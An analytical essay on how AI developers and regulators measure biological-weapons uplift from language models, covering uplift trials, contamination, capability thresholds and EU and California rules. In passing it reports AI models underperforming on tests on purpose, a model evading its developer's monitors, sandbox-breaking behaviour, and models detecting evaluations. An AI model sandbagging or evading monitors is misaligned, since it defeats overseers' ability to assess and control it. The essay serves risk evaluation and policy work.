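Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. They had to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common and harmless exercise that took about three days. All ten used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1 model. Three of those five succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without o1.

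With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in o1's favour about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three successes for the other group, but the successes it describes add up to two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike.

| Trial | People | Work | Internet only | With models |
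|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished the core tasks | 5.2% finished |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Three-day laboratory task | 1 of 5 succeeded at first attempt | 3 of 5 succeeded |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology questions and coding | About 5% correct | Just over 17% correct |

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how people use a model, because the studies are too small and people too varied for formal statistics. A careful description can indeed reveal problems that a success rate hides. In an earlier version of their study, for example, the model kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. But a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large the uplift could be, which a description can't show.

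Their advice to split the work into parts would help with both aims. If people can attempt the third part after failing the second, researchers learn about every part, and a few early failures don't ruin the comparison. Hong and colleagues did this only partly, since participants had to succeed at some tasks before they could try others.

RAND's small 2024 planning study used models from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Gupta and colleagues list a p-value of 0.64 for it, so a difference as large as the one observed would be common even if the models had no effect.

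### An attack has more than one stage

Even accurate and well-used advice may add little to an attacker's overall chance of success, because the chances at the necessary stages multiply. Suppose that an attacker would get through three stages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Each figure assumes success at the stages before it, so the chance of completing all three is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.10 percent

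If the first stage consists mostly of finding and understanding information, a model might raise that stage's probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9, but the overall probability would rise only to 0.18 percent. Even perfect information would raise it only to 0.20 percent. A model that raised the last stage's probability from 0.02 to 0.2 would multiply the overall probability by ten.

A knowledge test measures help with the first stage, so a model can score very high and still change an attacker's overall chance of success very little. This is the best argument against reading much into high scores. But a rise from 0.10 to 0.18 percent is also an 80 percent increase, and expected deaths would rise by the same proportion if the number of attempts and the harm from each success stayed the same. Whether that increase is small depends on how many deaths were expected to begin with.

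Multiplying averages can also underestimate the share of attackers who would succeed when they differ in skill. If half of a group would pass each of three stages with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with a probability of 0.1, the average at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 percent. The expected share who pass all three is actually (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or 36.5 percent, because the same capable people tend to pass every stage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out this kind of connection between stages.

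The table changes one assumption of the three-stage example at a time:

| Case | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10% |
| Better information | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.18% |
| Every stage becomes 1.42 times as likely | 0.71 | 0.142 | 0.0284 | 0.29% |
| A second route through stage 3, with a chance of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.59% |
| Automation of stage 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.60% |

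In the third row, a modest gain at every stage nearly triples the total. The 1.42 figure is Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task, used here for illustration. Nobody has measured the gain for a whole attack, and their trial showed no such effect on the number of people who completed the core sequence.

The fourth row shows what happens if a stage has a substitute. Someone who can't do a step may be able to pay another person to do it or choose a method that avoids it. If a second route has a 10 percent chance of working, the third stage becomes almost six times as likely to succeed, even if the model doesn't improve the original route. A model that points out the alternative could help an attacker more than one that explains the usual method perfectly.

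The second reply to the multiplication argument is automation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes systems that plan and carry out physical experiments on their own. It also reports that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) have beaten the median expert on some laboratory-automation tasks. When a machine does the pipetting, a practical stage becomes partly a programming problem, and models help novices far more with computer work than with lab work. An attacker would still need access to the equipment, so the 0.6 in the last row applies to a future in which such access is common.

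### How much skill is in the hands?

The third reply is that the practical stages may be easier than they look. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the traditional case that they are hard. It compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly while someone experienced supervises them. On this view, written instructions give a beginner only a small part of what they need.

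Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that this treats very different skills as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to run a whole procedure or recognise a common failure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills.

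Hong and colleagues' results support both sides to some extent. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells within eight weeks, though people had expected this to be difficult because it depends on unwritten skill. Yet only about 7 percent of that group completed the core sequence, even in a laboratory that had everything they needed. Basic manual skill therefore looks like a weak barrier, while getting a whole series of procedures to work is a much stronger one. Whether an attacker needs years of judgement depends on the attack, and outsiders can't easily check Jia and colleagues' claim about the simplest attacks without details that nobody should publish.

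In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further, arguing from examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial shows that guidance does not ensure success, since many novices received it from models and still failed. But the participants stopped after eight weeks and had to leave their questions in the laboratory each day, limits that a motivated attacker would not face. Brent and McKelvey want tests built around the tasks an attacker must complete, which would at least show which stage a high score refers to.

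### Scores inflated by familiar questions

A model can also get a high score because it saw the questions during training, a form of contamination. If it has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and has a true accuracy of *a* on the rest, its score will be:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

A model with a true accuracy of 40 percent that has memorised a fifth of the answers will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52 percent. If the alert threshold is 45 percent, the extra 12 points cause a false alarm.

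Public question sets are especially vulnerable to leaked answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from two of the public sets posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one set and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, so a model may have trained on the same pages. Blocking web access during the test doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

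Contamination usually raises scores, so a low score on a public test set is more trustworthy than a high one. But contamination can still cause a developer to miss a dangerous model when comparing it with an older one. Suppose the older model scored 57 percent but would have scored 50 percent without contamination. A new model with an uncontaminated score of 55 percent would look weaker, and the developer might clear it on the grounds that the older model was safe.

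Developers can use unpublished questions to check whether a model has already seen the published ones in training. They give the model a public set and a private set of similar difficulty, and treat a much higher score on the public set as a warning. This check depends on the private set staying private, which the developer can't be sure of once enough companies and contractors have handled it.

### How a dangerous model can get a low score

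Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason a model is underestimated, and it affects uplift trials as well as screening tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 25.3 percent on MBCT, the test of routine molecular biology, while the models alone scored 49.2 percent. The participants would often have done better by copying the best model's answers. Many spent time checking the models' work without the knowledge to do it well.

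A trial like this measures what people can do with a model today, but the uplift may grow as they learn to use it, even if the model doesn't change. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, users with some university training in biology may already gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Both laboratory trials described above recruited only novices, so they would have missed this difference. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate.

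A model can also score low because it refuses questions, and such scores may not last. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder misuse is too strong, because some participants may never have asked anything that would trigger a refusal. But the result is a good reason not to clear a model merely because it refused many test questions.

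A developer may also test a model with fewer tools than its users will have. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can take the first steps in using specialised biological software, which could let people use it without the expertise it normally requires. These first steps are well short of a finished design, and the researchers recommend testing design ability directly. If a developer screens only the model and someone later connects it to these tools, the earlier score does not describe the combined system.

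The developer can repeat the test when it adds a tool to its own product, but not when outsiders download the model's weights and add their own tools or train it further. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier for each way of releasing a model. The multiplier is 1 for a public online service, lower for a service restricted to trusted users, and can be higher for open weights. Anterola and colleagues don't have the evidence to set these values for biology.

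Before releasing Beam with downloadable weights, Reflection AI ran a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, another company's model, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reviewers checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection AI reports that the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant and that one participant's result was a significant outlier. It concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

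The trial is too weak to support that conclusion. It compared two models, which can show whether one helps more than the other, but both could still help much more than the internet alone. With so few people, the result would probably be inconclusive even if Beam helped moderately more than the other model. The trial also had no laboratory work, which Reflection AI acknowledges as a limitation, and it used an unfinished version of Beam that others can now improve.

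Even a strong test can miss a danger outside its subject. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes three ways in which AI might lower barriers to an attack: helping people to identify dangerous viruses, coaching them in the laboratory, or helping them to plan the operation and avoid the police. Most of the question sets that developers share concern laboratory coaching. A model that was mediocre at coaching but excellent at planning could score low enough to pass them all.

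Tests in one domain can also miss uplift in another. Amazon's planning trial confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, which WMDP's questions don't cover. A company that relied on the usual public tests of biology and chemistry would have had no score for that domain, and so no warning from its tests.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and underperform on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra proved able to do when OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Adding more questions reduces the effect of bad luck but wouldn't solve this problem. Adding more biology tests wouldn't solve it either, because a model that hid its ability on one would probably hide it on the others, and then a rule that starts a review after any single alert would fail too. Developers can instead look for odd patterns, such as a model that is excellent at ordinary molecular biology but poor at equally difficult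 questions about pathogens. Such a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent. For example, the non-refusing version of GPT-5 did worse than the ordinary one on HPCT, and nobody has suggested that it did so deliberately.

Even when long trials with people are too small to measure uplift precisely, they may be a useful check on screening scores. A novice who spends weeks asking how to keep cells alive looks much like any other student, so the conversations contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. If the model gives far better help in the trial than its screening score would suggest, the developer has good reason to distrust the score.

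## What replaces an alert threshold that every new model exceeds?

When every new model scores above an alert threshold, a developer learns nothing from the alert. By 2026, this was true of most of the standard biology tests. Developers have responded by turning to a higher capability threshold, adding a lower one, or relying on expert judgement instead of a score set in advance. Anthropic's 2026 decisions show why a company might give up fixed scores and what outsiders lose when it does.

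### An alarm that always sounds

How far an alert should change a developer's mind depends on how much likelier it is for a dangerous model than for a harmless one:

odds after the alert = odds before × (chance of an alert if dangerous / chance of an alert if harmless)

In the earlier example of 200 checkpoints, the fraction was 95/30, and an alert raised the chance that a checkpoint was dangerous from 5 to 14 percent. If the screen flags every checkpoint, the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 5 percent.

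Anthropic's quick biology tests are close to this point. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 80% | 84.5% | 81% |
| Long virology task 2 | 80% | 91.2% | 87% |
| VCT, with images | 22.1% (average expert) | 47.7% | 58% |

Mythos 5.1 is a stronger model than Opus 4.5, but it scored lower on both virology tasks. This may be because Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 count the best of five attempts. Either way, the scores on these two tasks don't show the ten months of progress between the models.

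Raising the threshold doesn't help much. On VCT, Anthropic measured 59 percent for Mythos 5 and 55 percent for Claude Opus 5. On an older version of the test, Mythos 5 scored 56 percent and Opus 5 scored 59 percent. A threshold of 57 percent would have flagged only Mythos 5 on the newer version and only Opus 5 on the older one. With 279 questions, the number in the latest public release, the standard error at these scores is about 3 points, so this reversal isn't surprising.

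A threshold that every new model exceeds does little harm when the developer has already made the decision it was meant to inform. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model crosses its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-1, but it treats its stronger models as if they do. It therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5. Another alert at this level would change nothing, and Anthropic says it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

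The difficulty lies with the next threshold up, where the safeguards would be new and the old tests can't separate the models.

### Anthropic's trials with experts

In 2025, Anthropic still set most of its criteria before testing, including those for its higher threshold, then called CBRN-4, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. It mainly used rule-out tests, which can clear a model but can't show that it is dangerous.

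Several of these tests were already becoming less useful by Opus 4.5. The model exceeded the rule-out threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. It scored 73.7 percent on a bioinformatics test, while human experts had scored 62.3 percent on part of that test. On a set of "creative biology" questions it scored 52.4 percent, while biology PhDs had scored 14 percent on a subset. Anthropic had no passing score for those questions because it didn't know which score would matter. It could only compare each model with the last, and it warned that this can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

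Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a trial with people. It tested whether a model helps experts write a detailed plan for synthesising a challenging virus, whereas the 2025 planning trial used novices. Uplift was 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, the figures Anterola and colleagues cite, against a criterion of 2. Anthropic confirms that Opus 4.5 stayed below the rule-out line, and judged that its models were still far from CBRN-4.

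Both statements can be true, because a rule-out line should sit well below the real danger, so a model can be close to the line while still far from the capability. But the line was about to stop being useful. Uplift had risen by 0.15 between the two models, and a further rise of 0.03 would have reached the line, after which Anthropic would have had to decide without it.

The blogger thezvi, who reviews each of Anthropic's system cards, agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with the decision to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to produce reliable answers for Opus 5.

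Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model Anthropic assessed under it, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card. The summary says the new policy puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk. The summary also lists CB-1 as "likely crossed".

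### A threshold that changed its wording

CB-2, the higher threshold in the new policy, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic changed the threshold's definition within months of adopting it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

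In the current version, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise need.

Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. But a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is headed "Updated threshold for development of novel biological and chemical weapons", which sounds like more than a clarification. The label matters less than the effect on the outcome. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to rule out that they had crossed the threshold.

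There is a decent case for the new wording, because it specifies a bottleneck that testers can look for, while "significantly help" is so loose that a good search engine might qualify. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the loss of that bottleneck a reasonable primary scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model could make a new weapon easier to develop in other ways, such as by letting an ordinary team try far more designs, without matching a leading specialist. He also expects the company to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

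Anthropic also changed a smaller criterion, for SecureBio's test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening of DNA orders and still work. For Opus 4.5, the threshold was full success with one pathogen against several screening methods. For Mythos 5.1, even the "low concern" level required success with all ten pathogens on at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met every grading criterion for one of the ten, so it fell far short of the new level but would have been at least close to the old one.

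Anthropic has good reason to distrust this test, since the automatic grader may wrongly pass some designs and wrongly fail others. It plans to drop the test. But a reader who saw only the 2026 result would not know that the same score might have raised an alarm a year earlier.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Its published reasons for the second decision are mostly shortcomings of the model, including weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

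Specialists in biology and chemistry worked through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is like consulting a world-leading one. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

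That last fact could serve as a criterion, and Anthropic clearly gives it weight. But Anthropic doesn't commit to any particular response if one expert gives a 4 or if the median reaches 3. With so few raters, the choice of criterion would matter a great deal. For example, if the two favourable chemists both meant 3, the chemists' median is 3 but their average is 2.

Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, also ran a planning exercise on a defensive problem. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams' plans, and the best generalist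 team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

This result fits Anthropic's conclusion least well, because CB-2 concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both think that generalists with the model largely overcame their gap in expertise. The evidence is limited, though, because the exercise had only five teams, the specialists weren't necessarily world-leading, and it tested only a plan on paper. No team worked without the model, so the generalists might have done nearly as well with a library, although seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model.

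Anthropic also had some of its STEM Fellows try to design a harmful agent. The Fellows said that the model challenged weak ideas, but that they had to draw on their own training to ask useful questions. The reviewers rated the resulting plans as only marginally feasible.

Whether the model's weaknesses keep it below CB-2 depends on who is using it. Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry the errors forward. A novice would struggle to catch them, but the team in the CB-2 definition is well resourced and presumably employs competent biologists who would catch at least some. To settle the question, such a team could work with the model on a long project, and an independent specialist could count the errors that remain.

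### What outside critics found missing

Independent critics of the public evidence agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they consider the evidence for this weak. The decision relies heavily on ratings that may come from fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. Such reviews are also slow, which will matter more as companies release models faster and use them internally before release.

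One of the automated tests also had a problem. Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics tested models on modelling and designing RNA sequences, and compared the results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Each model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens.

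A million tokens cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices, while two to three hours of a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour costs $300 to $750. Even allowing for the cost of the processor, the specialists had several times the model's budget, so the comparison may understate what the model could do. Anthropic could check this cheaply by running the test with larger budgets and publishing how the score changes. If the score levels off after a million tokens, a larger budget would not have helped the model.

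The critics also complain that nobody outside Anthropic checked the conclusion. METR tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to speed up AI research, but Anthropic doesn't report a comparable outside assessment of CB-2. The complaint is fair, though outsiders did produce part of the evidence, since outside specialists supplied some of the ratings and Frontier Design Group ran the planning exercise. No independent reviewer has seen all of the evidence, including the unpublished parts, and said whether it supports the conclusion.

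### Safeguards without a crossed threshold

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, but it still restricted access to their dual-use research biology capabilities. It releases each model in this class to the public as Fable, with stricter safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos.

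In practice, the CB-2 finding didn't determine whether to restrict the model. Since then, Anthropic has mostly adjusted how often its filters interfere with legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

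Anthropic's restrictions were a sensible precaution, but no published rule required them. The company could remove them on its own judgement, without any finding that the model had become less dangerous.

### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic's most recent case is Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, which the company again placed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the main results from the system card. Sixteen people worked on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on one involving rare-earth elements, again with a 16-hour limit. Twenty-seven of the 32 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

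The teams had 16 hours, or two ordinary working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. The earlier figure, for teams with Opus 5.5, was 4.2 times if they also had 16 hours. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model overrated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

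thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. He objects that nobody knows what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance. The objection seems right to me as far as the speed-up goes: 15 days would presumably have been acceptable, but so, for all anyone outside can tell, would 30.

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. This makes both exercises and tests harder to interpret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

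### Google DeepMind's lower level

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a "tracked capability level" below its critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, distinguishes this from an alert threshold, which only warns that the critical level may be near. The tracked level is a capability threshold in its own right, so a model that reaches it goes through a risk assessment and gets proportionate safeguards, even if it never comes near the critical level.

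Google has in effect added a level between its alert threshold and its critical capability level, and a model that reaches this level also requires action. This makes an alert threshold that every new model exceeds less of a problem, because somebody has to assess each model and the assessment has more than one possible result.

But the new level doesn't come with a new way of measuring. For CBRN weapons, the definitions of the tracked and critical levels are nearly identical, but one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm. The post criticises Google for not explaining the difference. If a model made an attack that killed 50 people more likely, but not one that killed 5,000, an outsider couldn't say which level applied.

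Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* quotes Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, as saying in July 2026 that the company would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate safeguards. She said its models hadn't reached that level, which leaves open whether any has reached the tracked level.

OpenAI has a similar gap between its High and Critical levels. Its 2025 tests provide little evidence of whether a model has reached Critical, and the main text of its 2025 framework sets no score for that level. Precaution would also be much more disruptive at Critical than at High, because OpenAI would have to pause development as well as add safeguards. A company in that position has a strong reason to conclude that a model hasn't reached the threshold when the evidence is unclear.

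### Warning levels between the thresholds

One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, each tied to something a developer can measure. The argument for these levels starts from the difficulty of showing that a model has crossed CB-2, which requires evidence covering nearly the whole path to a new weapon. A company can't ethically test that path, but it can show that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 by pointing to one step where the model is weak, so even an honest reviewer will tend to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

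Part of this imbalance is justified, because one real barrier can be enough to stop an attack. But a company may know only that the model did poorly at some stage in a short exercise, which is weak evidence that the stage would stop a determined team.

With warning levels, partial evidence would be enough to require a response, and the company would have to justify not acting. Time to completion is one candidate measure. The table applies three invented levels to the graders' estimates of how long the work would take without the model:

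| Level set before testing | Response | Opus 5.5 (8.4 days) | Mythos 5.2 (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | Outside experts review the evidence | Reached | Reached |
| 10 working days | Dual-use biology for vetted users only | Not reached | Reached |
| 20 working days | Treat as CB-2 unless outsiders agree it isn't | Not reached | Not reached |

Anthropic might have chosen different numbers, and it had already restricted dual-use biology in earlier models. But anyone could have seen in advance what the 15 days would mean. Time also has no upper limit, so a measure of time won't saturate the way a percentage does.

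The amount of expert correction a plan needs may be a better measure, because it tracks the weakness that Anthropic's decisions depend on. Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to repair a plan that a competent team made with one model, and 10 hours to repair a plan made with its successor. The successor has come much closer to replacing the specialist, even if both plans failed as written.

Both measures are less objective than they look. The 15 days are the graders' guess rather than a timed result, and the figure would change with the task, so a company could keep it low by picking easier tasks. The levels are only comparable if the tasks, the time limit and the kind of participant stay the same from model to model, and Anthropic's planning exercise changed subject between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. No evidence yet shows how many days correspond to real danger, so the first levels would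 be as arbitrary as the old alert thresholds, though they would still commit the company to something.

### Fixed criteria or judgement?

The case against fixed criteria is mostly practical. Anthropic's criteria from May 2025 were out of date within a year, and some had faults that only became clear in use. One required five times the control group's score, which no model could have achieved. A company that had committed to the DNA-screening test would now be basing decisions on a test it no longer trusts. Experts can also recognize when a plan that looks excellent on paper would fail in practice, which a preset score can't show.

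Judgement has so far produced defensible answers. Both thezvi and the critics of the Mythos 5.1 evidence agree with the CB-2 decisions they examined, because the models still have obvious weaknesses. The method will matter when they no longer do, and by then the people making these decisions will be judging a slightly better version of a model they cleared a few months earlier.

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows the benefit of using a number. Part of the threshold is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated a factor of 1.88 for Mythos 5.2, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. He could argue from those figures that the company was unable to rule out a factor of 2. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had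 determined the threshold was met, based on the progress it expected from future models. The number didn't lead Anthropic to the right decision at release, but it let a critic correctly dispute that decision. Nobody could make the same kind of argument about CB-2, because it has no numerical threshold.

I'd therefore keep the expert judgement and have the company write down, before each round of testing, which results would change its mind. It should be free to revise those criteria when a test turns out to be bad, as long as it reports the next model's result under both the old version and the new. Anthropic already did this with VCT for Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and it added only two numbers to a paragraph.

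## What do laws and outside reviewers require of these thresholds?

Neither the European Union's code for advanced AI nor California's law sets a test score at which a developer must act. The EU code is stricter, because companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin and usually let outsiders test their models. California mainly requires companies to publish their own rules and follow them. Reviewers who graded those rules found few numbers in them, and a 2026 attempt to derive one minimum threshold for all developers produced no usable number for biology.

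### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code sets out one way to meet those duties, but companies don't have to sign it and can show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later.

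The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, including CBRN weapons. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If a model reaches the top tier, the signatory must therefore add a higher one.

When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The margin must account for later improvements to the model, tests that don't bring out its full abilities, and the chance that users will get around the safeguards. The company must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. It can't go ahead until the risk is acceptable. But the Code gives no figure for the margin or for acceptable risk, so the company chooses both and has to justify them.

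Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's capabilities as a realistic attacker would, and they must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. That would be long enough for question sets and red-teaming, but not for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one with 153 novices.

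Qualified outside evaluators who don't depend financially on the developer must also test the model. There are two exceptions. A company can go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was released before the Code.

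To use the second exception, the company has to show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and the specific risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The risk comparison is weak when the biology tests are saturated. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, scored lower than the much older Opus 4.5 on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks. The test of general ability would presumably have shown the difference, but it might miss a model that had improved mainly in biology.

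By the time the model goes on sale, the company must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on it. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It also includes at least five randomly chosen answers from the model for each relevant test. The company can redact this report only if national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive material.

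### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their capability thresholds and how they use third parties to assess the risks. Developers can choose their own thresholds, and the law doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator.

Once a company has published its framework, it can be fined for breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, but says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a violation is easier to prove when a company has promised a review whenever a model scores above 60 percent on a test than when it has promised one "where appropriate."

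According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the New York law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

A company could comply with these texts and still not be safe. In November 2025, METR (2025) updated a template framework based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels and would not recommend this approach if the regulations didn't exist.

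### How OpenAI turned the duties into tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its published framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU Code. The minimum harm it defines as severe is about the same as in the state laws and far lower than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The table compares some of the Code's requirements with what OpenAI published for CBRN weapons.

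| The EU Code requires | OpenAI's framework provides |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers | Three tiers described in words, with examples |
| At least one tier the model hasn't reached | Tier 3, for as long as no model reaches it |
| A safety margin | "Appropriate" margins, such as treating a model as over a threshold that OpenAI can't rule out |
| Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
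| An updated report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions | A decision every six months on whether to update |

None of OpenAI's CBRN tiers contains a number, although the company says they quantify what models can do. A model reaches Tier 2, for instance, if it gives novices "meaningful" help. The public version of the framework omits the indicative thresholds that would make the tiers measurable in practice. The AI Office is entitled to the full version, but even that may not include these thresholds, because the Code requires only a "high-level description" of the company's processes.

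Tiers 2 and 3 also mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI again cites the need for classified information, but the Code's definition of the risk covers all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI could argue that it needs only one set of tiers for CBRN as a whole. If that is right, a company can satisfy the Code without any threshold for nuclear or radiological help.

### Checking what companies report

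Outsiders need to know how a company ran its tests before they can judge its conclusion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

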